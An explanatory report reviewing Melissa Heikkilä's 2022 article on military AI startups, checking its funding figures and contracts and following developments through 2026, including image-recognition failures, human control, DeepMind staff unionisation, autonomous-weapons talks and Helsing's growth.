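# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on the boom in military AI startups

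## What Heikkilä reported in July 2022

Military AI is software that learns from data or acts with some independence, used by armed forces for tasks ranging from paperwork and image analysis to choosing targets. Both large arms manufacturers and defence startups supply it. The startups are young companies that sell mainly to armed forces and usually depend on venture capital, which is money invested in exchange for a share of ownership in the hope of fast growth. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave these companies a new argument for their products and, it seemed, new customers. On 7 July that year, in the MIT Technology Review article *Why business is booming for military AI startups*, Heikkilä (2022) reported that the war had added urgency to the push for AI on the battlefield and that startups had the most to gain from it.

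Heikkilä had joined the magazine two months earlier. She had covered AI policy at Politico Europe and worked at The Economist and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, according to Talking Biz News. In January 2025 she moved to the Financial Times as its AI correspondent.

### An unpopular trade

The companies Heikkilä wrote about claimed their software could screen résumés, process satellite data, pick out targets in images and find patterns that help soldiers decide faster. They said their drones could conduct surveillance, attack or carry supplies.

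Fortune (2024) reported that for years many in Silicon Valley regarded defence as anathema, while a small group of politically outspoken founders and investors, such as Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, embraced it. In 2018, staff protests pushed Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone imagery.

European startups had an even harder time. Mainstream venture funds mostly turned them down, and Helsing, a German military AI company founded in 2021, could raise its first money only from family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families. David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told Sifted that nobody could make a strong commercial case for investing because Europe had thought war was a thing of the past, research budgets had shrunk and governments bought slowly. After the invasion, Sifted found, even funds with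 environmental and social criteria were buying into defence companies.

### The evidence of demand

Heikkilä opened with a sales pitch from Alexander Karp, chief executive of the American data analytics company Palantir. Exactly two weeks after the invasion, Karp published an open letter urging European leaders to modernise their arsenals with Silicon Valley's help. Heikkilä quoted his call for governments to work with "disruptive companies that seek to dislodge the grip of entrenched contractors". She counted Palantir among the startups, a loose use of the word, since the company's shares already traded on the stock market.

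A letter like Karp's is evidence only that a company wanted to sell, so Heikkilä turned to governments for evidence of demand. The UK Ministry of Defence had published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) on 15 June. It is a policy paper, and she attached no sum to it. The defence secretary's foreword mentions the invasion, but it begins with the Integrated Review, the government's security review from a year earlier, so the war was at most part of the reason for the strategy.

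Her other evidence came in sums of money, and they were of very different kinds.

| Sum in the article | Purpose | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| NATO: $1 billion | Startups and venture funds working on several technologies, AI among them | Pledged, over 15 years |
| Germany: just under half a billion | Military research and AI | Authorised, nearly all for later years |
| European Commission: $1 billion | New defence technologies | Earmarked |
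| United States: $8 billion a year | Pentagon AI research | Urged by an advisory commission |
| United States: $874 million | AI development in fiscal year 2022 | Requested from Congress |
| China: at least $1.6 billion a year | AI-related military equipment | Spent, by an outside estimate |

NATO was planning its fund before the war. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, allied ministers signed a declaration of intent for it in October 2021 and promised to settle its role and financing by the Madrid summit the following summer. There, on 30 June 2022, 22 allies signed a letter of commitment. NATO's (2022) list of signatories does not include the United States or France. The fund's €1 billion, which MeriTalk converted to $1.04 billion at the time, comes to about €67 million a year if spread evenly. That has to cover AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, new materials,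 energy and space, among other fields.

The German sum shrinks the most when checked against the budget. The German government's *Wirtschaftsplan Sondervermögen* (2022) is the budget plan for the special fund, worth about €100 billion, that Germany created for its armed forces after the invasion. Its line for "research, development and artificial intelligence" provides €5 million for 2022 and lets the government commit another €422 million in later years. The line covers three projects. Two are for navigation that works despite enemy interference, and the plan mentions AI only for the third, the surveillance and protection of large areas. The plan authorises more than four times as much in later years, €1.9 billion, for clothing and personal equipment such as boots and night-vision goggles.

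The largest sum the article gave for AI itself was a recommendation. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US government advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had called for the Pentagon to raise its AI research budget to $8 billion a year by 2025. The Pentagon was then spending about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* describes all its amounts as initial estimates for Congress and the executive branch to consider.

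Heikkilä compared this with the $874 million that the Pentagon had requested. She attributed the figure to a March 2022 Pentagon report, but it appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by GAO, Congress's auditor. The request was less than 4% above the previous year's $841 million, and the war cannot have influenced it because it covered a fiscal year that began in October 2021. Heikkilä and GAO both warned that the request left out some of the Pentagon's investment in AI.

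There was no official figure for China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) went through more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. They used these contracts to estimate that the Chinese military probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment, and they called this a minimum.

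The Chinese figure is far higher than $874 million, and Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Heikkilä of an American push "to reach parity". Yet CSET judged Chinese spending roughly equal to that of the US military. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* gave CSET's full range for China as $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. It also cited earlier estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. By these estimates, the United States spends less than China if those systems are excluded and probably more if they are included.

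These sums can't be added together because they mix euros with dollars, single years with a fifteen-year fund, and research with finished equipment. Some also share a funder, since Germany contributes to NATO's fund and the European Union's budget as well as financing its own programme. They do support the narrower claim that European governments had promised money for this kind of technology by July 2022. Little of it can have reached companies by then. NATO was still putting together an investment team when Sifted wrote about its fund.

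### Why armies were slow to buy

Heikkilä reported obstacles to adoption as well as demand. Arnaud Guérin, chief executive of Preligens, a French startup that sells AI surveillance, said many countries were talking up AI but struggling to get from concept to deployment. He said this was partly because a few large contractors dominate the defence industry in most countries and know more about hardware than about AI software.

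The other difficulty was time, because a military contract can span decades while a startup has about a year to get off the ground. Until a contract arrives, the startup pays its staff with its investors' money. If that money runs out before procurement (the process by which a government chooses, tests and buys equipment) is complete, the company fails however good its product is. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, feared that startups would go bankrupt while waiting and that good engineers would give up and leave for Facebook or Google. Ngor Luong, who studied AI investment at CSET, said these companies have to "stay in business for a long time". That presumably favours startups with rich and patient backers over those with the best software.

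Mark Warner, founder of Faculty, a data analytics company that works with the British military, called some of the hoops behind the delay "totally critical" because the security concerns are real, but thought others mainly protect the incumbents. Kahn described a similar dilemma for armies, which may field dangerous and broken systems if they hurry or miss the technology if they wait. The Pentagon had chosen to hurry, and in June 2022 it put Craig Martell, previously head of AI at the ride-hailing company Lyft, in charge of a new office for data and AI. Martell told Bloomberg that the job was to change the department's culture.

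Guérin, Boyle and Warner all had something to sell or an investment to protect, so their complaint needs independent support, and it has some. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of the arms industry, found that most Pentagon funding still went to five big contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. GAO auditors examined nine Pentagon strategies and plans for AI and found that none fully described the resources required, and only one fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures. These planning gaps would make the Pentagon a slow customer even without the incumbents.

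After 2022, startup founders and investors, including the chief executives of Palantir and the weapons startup Anduril, wrote to the US defence secretary to criticise "antiquated" buying methods, The Decoder reported. In October 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was still arguing that mergers among contractors had ruined the country's defence industry and that speed and deregulation would fix it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

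### Two contracts

Heikkilä cited two American deals as evidence that the market was nonetheless opening. Anduril won a $1 billion contract, which she dated to February 2022, and Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, won a $250 million contract in January.

Anduril's award also dates from January, about a month before the invasion. US Special Operations Command chose the company to defend its forces against drones using Lattice, software that identifies and classifies threats. According to the Pentagon's notice, reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *Anduril Awarded $967 Million US Special Operations Contract for Counter-unmanned Systems* (2022), the command may order up to $967,599,957 of work until January 2032. It committed $1,096,092 at the time of the award, about 0.1% of the maximum.

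The contract still mattered. Anduril beat eleven competitors for it, and already held a five-year, $99 million agreement for counter-drone technology from the summer before. Weeks before the award, Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, asked a defence forum whether anyone could "actually make big money" in the field, and answered that there had been no big wins so far. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, told Breaking Defense (2022) that the award was "hugely significant" as a signal to startups. But he also pointed out that Special Operations Command had long been the most entrepreneurial part of the Pentagon, and described the larger services as highly risk-averse and poor partners for young companies. The award is therefore weak evidence that the larger services would also buy from startups.

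The Scale AI deal was much smaller than it seemed. Scale AI announced a "$249 million-ceiling Blanket Purchase Agreement", a standing arrangement that lets government agencies order testing and evaluation of AI. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), for which the army set up the scheme, stated that 79 vendors had received such agreements, with a ceiling of up to $15 million for each award. DataRobot (2022), another of these vendors, announced the same $249 million in February, so the figure looks like the limit for the whole scheme. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, a commercial database's entry on Scale's agreement, shows that no money has been committed under it. Such databases can miss orders, but the agreement made Scale an approved supplier without guaranteeing it $250 million.

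Both deals fit Heikkilä's point that startups were "finally getting a look in", but they came before the war, so they are not evidence that the invasion caused this change.

### Who was speaking

Heikkilä gave her sources' jobs, from which a reader can work out most of their interests. Karp, Guérin and Warner ran companies that stood to win orders. Two months after the open letter, Karp forecast that Palantir's commercial revenue in the United States would double to $400 million, growth that Fortune (2022) attributed partly to the conflict in Europe. Guérin's company, Preligens, also got some publicity from Heikkilä's article and displays extracts on its website, with Guérin's remarks moved to the top.

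Boyle was the only investor. A venture capital firm profits when the companies it backs grow, and companies in this field grow by winning government contracts, so faster procurement would have directly benefited Andreessen Horowitz.

Several other people in the article worked to get AI adopted. Yll Bajraktari had been executive director of the NSCAI and had moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which lobbies for more use of AI across the United States. Martell had a mandate to increase the Pentagon's use of AI. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI. Fortune (2023) noted that Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in Rebellion Defense, a military AI company with US Air Force contracts. Heikkilä named Schmidt as one of the loudest voices for military AI but did not mention the investment.

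The researchers had no products to sell. Besides Kahn and Luong, they were Arthur Holland Michel, a drone expert who had written for the UN's disarmament research institute; Heiko Borchert of the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg; and Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Some had ties to governments or to one another. Borchert's observatory is at a university that belongs to the German armed forces. Payne had consulted for the British and American governments and wrote a study of British defence AI, *Bright Prospects* (2022), for the observatory. None of this discredits what they told Heikkilä, though demand for work on military AI does grow as armies take more interest in it.

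The critics were campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and two academics, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who was also advising the US Federal Trade Commission, and Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University. They stood to gain influence, but not contracts. Whittaker told Heikkilä that the push for military AI had more to do with enriching technology companies than with improving military operations. In an article for Prospect magazine, Whittaker and Suchman had argued that the industry's supporters were reviving Cold War language to present Big Tech as "critical national infrastructure", too important to break up or regulate, and were presenting a choice as inevitable. The argument fits Schmidt and the NSCAI well, but it fits Guérin and Warner less well, because they complained that governments already protected a different set of big companies.

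## Her questions about reliability and human control

Whittaker and Suchman questioned the industry's motives, and Heikkilä also doubted whether its products worked. Payne told her that armies were still experimenting with AI, sometimes without much success. As a modest example of AI in a real operation, she cited the British army's 2021 announcement that it had used AI in an operation for the first time, to provide information about the terrain and surroundings. She called the press release vaguely worded.

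### Why battlefields confuse image recognition

Heikkilä wrote that combat zones offer little relevant training data and that autonomous systems may therefore fail in a "complex and unpredictable manner". She took the phrase from Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel argued that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and that such data are hard to get in war. Some data will be missing or of poor quality, and the enemy may deliberately supply false data.

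Image recognition software can make mistakes because of how it learns. Developers give it thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. It can rely on any feature that separates one label from another, including features that have nothing to do with the object.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya trained recognition software on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. To find out what the software relied on, Shaya repeated the experiment with the vehicles blanked out, and again with the backgrounds blanked out.

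| What the recogniser saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, the software could usually identify the vehicle from the background alone. The background was misleading in new scenes, and accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya removed it. But this explains only part of the failure, because a recogniser given only the vehicle still got more than two-thirds of the new images wrong.

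Changing the viewing angle had a similar effect. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. Shaya then added images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images, and the software mostly mistook them for types that did have them. An army that adds images of most vehicle types from a new angle could therefore make its software worse at recognising the rest.

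Shaya's recogniser was a laboratory model, and the vehicles were civilian. Evidence from Ukraine is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, and the researchers linked the differences to video quality. They had not trained the model for the task, so a purpose-built system might do better.

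The Pentagon did have purpose-built systems. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

That cull supports Heikkilä, but it is also the best reply to her. Armies can test software, discard what fails and collect better data for the rest, although training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. How far this helps depends on whether testing reveals the important failures. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests show that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to look out for that mistake. But if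 no test included hot radiators, and an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of them for a group of people, soldiers may not find out until after the shooting.

Holland Michel called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR (2021) released the paper. "Unforeseeable" seems too strong for some of them, since anyone could have predicted snow in Ukraine. It is much harder to predict which of the many differences between a training set and a battlefield will matter, and an enemy will be looking for those differences too. Popular Science describes researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a self-driving Tesla sped up to 85.

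### Control without checking every decision

The official response to unreliable machines is to keep people in control of them. The Pentagon and NATO had both published ethical guidelines by the time Heikkilä wrote, and she identified human control as one of their key concepts. Payne thought human control would not last. He told Heikkilä that autonomous systems are useful because they decide faster than people can and on a larger scale, so an army that insists on having lawyers check "each and every decision" is "hamstringing" itself.

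Neither the Pentagon's nor NATO's AI principles require a person to approve each decision. The Pentagon's five principles, adopted in 2020, require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's principles of 2021 are similar. An army could follow both sets and still let a machine choose among targets within limits that people had set.

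People can set those limits long before an attack by restricting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) describes human control as spread along a chain of politicians, developers, commanders and operators. Some governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons had also said that control need not mean direct, manual control. On this view, Payne draws too stark a choice between speed and control. Spazian and colleagues thought that limited autonomy could be feasible and lawful for certain tasks under certain conditions, but that a system carrying out a whole mission by itself was probably neither.

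But limits of this kind depend on reliability, because the people who set them must be able to predict roughly what the system will do inside them. A commander who does not know that a recogniser fails in woodland has no reason to keep it out of woodland. An off switch only helps if somebody notices the failure in time. Even when people make the decision to attack, they may be acting on a machine's mistake. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports that an area probably contains few civilians. The soldiers who act on the report would not necessarily know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving fight they might have no time to check.

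The guidelines are also voluntary, as Heikkilä pointed out in NATO's case. In October 2022 NATO agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members apply its principles, beginning with a certification standard. The board can give advice and spread good practice, but it can't stop a member from buying or using a weapon, because national governments make those decisions.

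### Whether adoption is a choice

Whittaker is right that military AI enriches technology companies, since they sell it for profit, but that doesn't show whether armies need the products. Events since 2022 are a better test of the argument she made with Suchman, that supporters present a choice as inevitable.

Google gave up its Maven contract in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose", terms that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted in some form, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The Pentagon responded by ordering the armed forces and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic challenged in court. Companies could therefore refuse,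 and the harm to Anthropic came from a government decision. That fits Whittaker and Suchman's argument better than it fits the idea of an unstoppable technology. However, Maven continued without Google, so one company's refusal did not change what the Pentagon could do.

Suchman has since extended the argument to universities. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, especially those aimed at AI researchers, and argued that even calls for "basic research" enlist academics in a war-fighting agenda. Suchman told Tech Policy Press that she came of age during the Vietnam War and has long been a critic of both AI and American militarism.

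One argument for adopting military AI is the threat from China. In 2024, Palantir's Shyam Sankar wrote that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and that the Chinese threat required the Pentagon to adopt new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Palantir sells that technology, but the Pentagon was already worried about China. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because it feared a war with China in which American forces might lack the control of the air they had in Afghanistan and Iraq.

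Soldiers wanted the software too. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting system that grew out of Project Maven. CSET chose the case as a success story, so it can't show how often such partnerships work, but it is evidence that the Army had a use for the product and that companies didn't simply push it on them.

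Payne also gave Heikkilä a moral argument for adoption, which is that AI might reduce casualties by making war more targeted. But Payne also warned against creating "a robot mercenary force" that would distance a society from the violence done on its behalf.

So far, there is much better public evidence about the speed of AI targeting than about its precision. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that large language models had made the targeting process five times faster. An army could use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to hit more targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in 2026, nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*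 (2026). The humanitarian argument depends on how many strikes hit the wrong thing, which these figures don't show.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended Heikkilä's "good article" on Twitter the day after it appeared. His one-sentence summary covered the rush to adopt military AI and the difficulties of the companies supplying it, but not the ethical objections that take up the last part of the article.

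### Google's staff

The article treated the protests at Google as the moment when those objections had the most force. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, several resigned, and the company abandoned the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That year Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, signed a pledge not to work on lethal AI, as did Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computing. DeepMind's staff could also cite an earlier promise, as Fortune (2024) noted, since Google reportedly agreed when it bought the company in 2014 never to use its technology for military purposes.

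The company and its leaders made these promises and could change their minds. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google in a letter to end its contracts with military organisations. Management met with them but reportedly refused. In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge. By then Hassabis was suggesting that companies in democratic countries should work together to support security.

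Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to the lost pledge and to reports that Google was supplying the Israeli defence ministry. Five colleagues had recently quit over similar concerns, and one engineer told the paper that "people feel duped". The FT also reported that outsiders did not know whether Israeli forces were using bought-in AI or their own software to generate targets in Gaza. Heikkilä had joined the FT that January, but The Jewish Chronicle's detailed account of the story, *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025), does not name the FT reporter.

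In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Nolan reported that employees blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and the industry's spending on AI for their loss of bargaining power since 2018.

Some of them turned to formal bargaining instead. In May the Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, though the wider workforce had not voted. The campaigners want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli armed forces, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

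Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through the public mediation service ACAS. Staff felt ignored in those talks, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED broke the news. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarised it and included Google's reply that it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. They hoped that more than half of the London office's 1,200 employees would take part, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

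Even if DeepMind staff win union recognition, they might not get a say over weapons. Google described the request it rejected as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). If recognition covers only those subjects, the union could ask for a right to refuse military work, but Google would not have to negotiate over it. A recognised union would still make future protests easier to organise. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always come from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

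### Rules for weapons and responsibility for mistakes

If company pledges and voluntary guidelines can't be relied on, the alternative is law. Heikkilä wrote in July 2022 that the prospect of restrictions looked "as remote as ever", and she had good grounds. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, UN secretary-general António Guterres and governments such as New Zealand's wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that machines should not have power over life and death, and that biased algorithms could do disproportionate harm to marginalised groups. The United States, France and Britain, all big military spenders, opposed a global ban. UN talks ended without agreement on one in December 2021, as Dawes (2021) reported in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*. Dawes also cited a report to the UN Security Council which suggested that autonomous weapons might have already killed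 people in Libya's civil war in 2020.

Her judgement held for more than four years, until governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Rules are therefore less remote than they were in 2022, but two of the most important military powers may never agree to be bound by them.

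New rules may also leave out much of the technology Heikkilä wrote about. Much military AI finds or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. Rules written only for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, would probably not cover it.

The deadliest known case in which AI may have played a part involves a system of that second kind, Maven, which Palantir supplies. American forces were using it during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*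 (Outlook India, 2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Different people would be responsible under these two explanations. If the target records were out of date, whoever maintained them is primarily responsible, and the same mistake could have happened without AI. If officers approved the target because software recommended it, human control was only formal. Both explanations may be true, and only the Pentagon has the records to establish how much each contributed.

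Spazian and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty in 2021. They wrote that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could have anticipated, but that everyone knows autonomous systems fail, and this knowledge might itself be a reason to anticipate harm. If the press reports are right, Minab looks like an easier case, because outdated intelligence is a familiar danger in war and a commander who ignored warnings about it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

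The suppliers may know less than the commanders about the part their AI plays in a strike. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

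## How the boom developed from 2022 to 2026

Heikkilä mainly argued that the war had made military AI more urgent and that startups had the most to gain. Investment since then supports this argument, although most of the money came in 2025 and 2026, well after her article appeared.

### What the investment totals count

European startups in "defence, security and resilience" raised a record $5.2 billion of venture capital in 2024, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2025), which 22 allies had just committed to when Heikkilä wrote. The fund calculated the total with Dealroom, a company that tracks startups. Investment had grown by 30% in two years. It then grew by 55% in 2025, to $8.7 billion, according to Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026). Growth of 55% implies about $5.6 billion for 2024, so Dealroom has presumably revised the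 earlier figure.

Both totals cover much more than military AI, including quantum computers, nuclear fusion, batteries and biotechnology. Three of the largest investments of 2025 went to the quantum computing companies Quantinuum and IQM and to Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. Together they raised $1.7 billion, a fifth of the year's total. The two categories that the report classes as defence received about $2.6 billion, and even those include satellites and rockets.

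Dealroom also counts funding for defence startups separately. By this count, they raised $1 billion in 2024, according to Resilience Media's *European defence tech funding surges* (2025); $2.6 billion in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe's $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026); and $7.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Funding focus* (2025) gives a still narrower Dealroom count.

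| What Dealroom counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, security and resilience, including quantum computing, fusion and drug discovery | $5.2 billion, later about $5.6 billion | $8.7 billion | – |
| Defence startups | $1 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion by 20 September |
| Defence startups, narrowest count | $605 million | $971 million in the first half | – |

Investment in defence startups had almost tripled, although the $7.4 billion for 2026 is lower than the $8.7 billion for 2025 because it covers only part of the year. Dealroom expects about $10.5 billion for the whole of 2026, close to what the year would total if investment continued at the same pace.

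Most of this money went to very few companies. Seven investment rounds account for more than 85% of the 2026 total, as Nexithon Technologies pointed out, which leaves at most $1.1 billion for all other defence startups in Europe. The wider count shows a similar pattern in 2025. Rounds of $100 million or more brought in $4.7 billion, up 154%, while investment in the youngest companies fell by 10%. Boyle had feared that startups would run out of money while they waited for contracts, and the youngest companies, which are most at risk of this, have benefited least from the boom.

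The invasion had made investors less wary of defence, but the surge began three years later, so the invasion can't fully explain it. People in the industry said in Sifted's *How Ukraine changed defence tech* (2025) that Europe could no longer count on the United States to defend it, and that explanation fits the timing better.

### Helsing

Helsing is the main European test of Heikkilä's thesis. Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded the company in Munich in 2021. Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek, invested €100 million before the invasion, so the war did not prompt Helsing's first large investment.

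The war did bring in other investors. In 2024 Helsing raised €450 million in a round led by the American firm General Catalyst and joined by the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing further strengthens European defence capabilities with funding round*. In June 2025 it raised €600 million at a valuation of about €12 billion. That round made up roughly 70% of the narrowest Dealroom count for the first half of the year. In July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced another $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, which was almost a third higher than its valuation the year before.

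Helsing at first sold software that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one picture of the battlefield. It began building its own machines about two years before the 2026 funding round. *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* (Coulter, 2026) reports Scherf saying that customers wanted AI in the field sooner. A company that sells only software has to wait until someone else's aircraft or vehicle can run it. Hardware also brings in larger orders, which may matter to investors who have paid for fast growth.

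Helsing's first attack drone was the HF-1, developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, and its second was the faster HX-2. In May 2025 the company presented underwater surveillance drones and said its Lura software analyses their recordings (Gosselin-Malo, *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*, 2025). It is also developing the CA-1 Europa, a 36-foot unmanned jet weighing up to four tons at takeoff. Helsing reported that Centaur, the software meant to fly the jet, had repeatedly outmaneuvered human pilots in simulated dogfights. The jet is expected to make its first test flight in 2027 (ntv, *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten*, 2026). In October 2026 the company unveiled two interceptor missiles for shooting down fast attack drones, each costing less than $100,000 (Sprenger, *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's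 fast-flying Geran drones*, 2026).

Helsing has also kept a software business. In early 2025 it partnered with Mistral, a French developer of large language models that was seeking military contracts of its own. The two companies planned AI models that combine vision, language and action, so that a machine could interpret its surroundings and take instructions in ordinary language. In June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to write software for a "combat cloud", which Berlin wanted to salvage from a failed European fighter programme (Stan, 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*). In November the company presented Clarity, a platform for processing large amounts of military data. Linnemann (2026) announced it in *Clarity*, under a German headline that translates as "Helsing is doing AI again".

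Helsing tells European governments that it will make them less dependent on others, and it has no contracts with the US government. Yet much of the money in its 2026 funding round came from American investors such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs (Dina, 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*). The company says Europeans still own most of it.

### The Spotify boycott

Ek's company led the June 2025 round, and Ek chaired Helsing while running Spotify. Several musicians left the streaming service in response. The British band Massive Attack objected that fans' money and artists' work ended up funding lethal technology, and the American band Xiu Xiu complained that Spotify used music money to invest in "AI war drones".

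Many people came to believe that Israel was using Helsing's products in Gaza. EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott* found no evidence for this and traced how the idea spread. Massive Attack announced that it was leaving Spotify in the same statement in which it backed No Music for Genocide, a separate campaign to withdraw music from Israel. The band called the two causes distinct, but many readers confused them. Xiu Xiu then suggested a link to Israel without offering evidence, and activists in Spain threw red paint at an FC Barcelona shop because Spotify sponsors the club. Other posts pointed out that Saab, a Helsing investor, has Israeli suppliers, which is true but doesn't show that Helsing's drones were used in Gaza. Helsing said Ukraine was the only war zone where its technology was used.

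The original objection still stood despite the false claim, because Ek had invested in a weapons company. The boycott had little visible effect on either business. Spotify's paid subscriptions grew by 12% in the year to September 2025, and Helsing's next funding round was about two and a half times the size of its previous one. Ek stepped down as Spotify's chief executive in January 2026 and became its executive chairman. Spotify said the decision had nothing to do with the controversy.

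### How Ukraine serves as a testing ground

Companies send products to the front, soldiers use them in combat and report problems, and engineers change the product before the next delivery. The HX-2 is one of the better-documented examples because a reporter watched a Ukrainian crew use it near Pokrovsk in March 2026 (DW, *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

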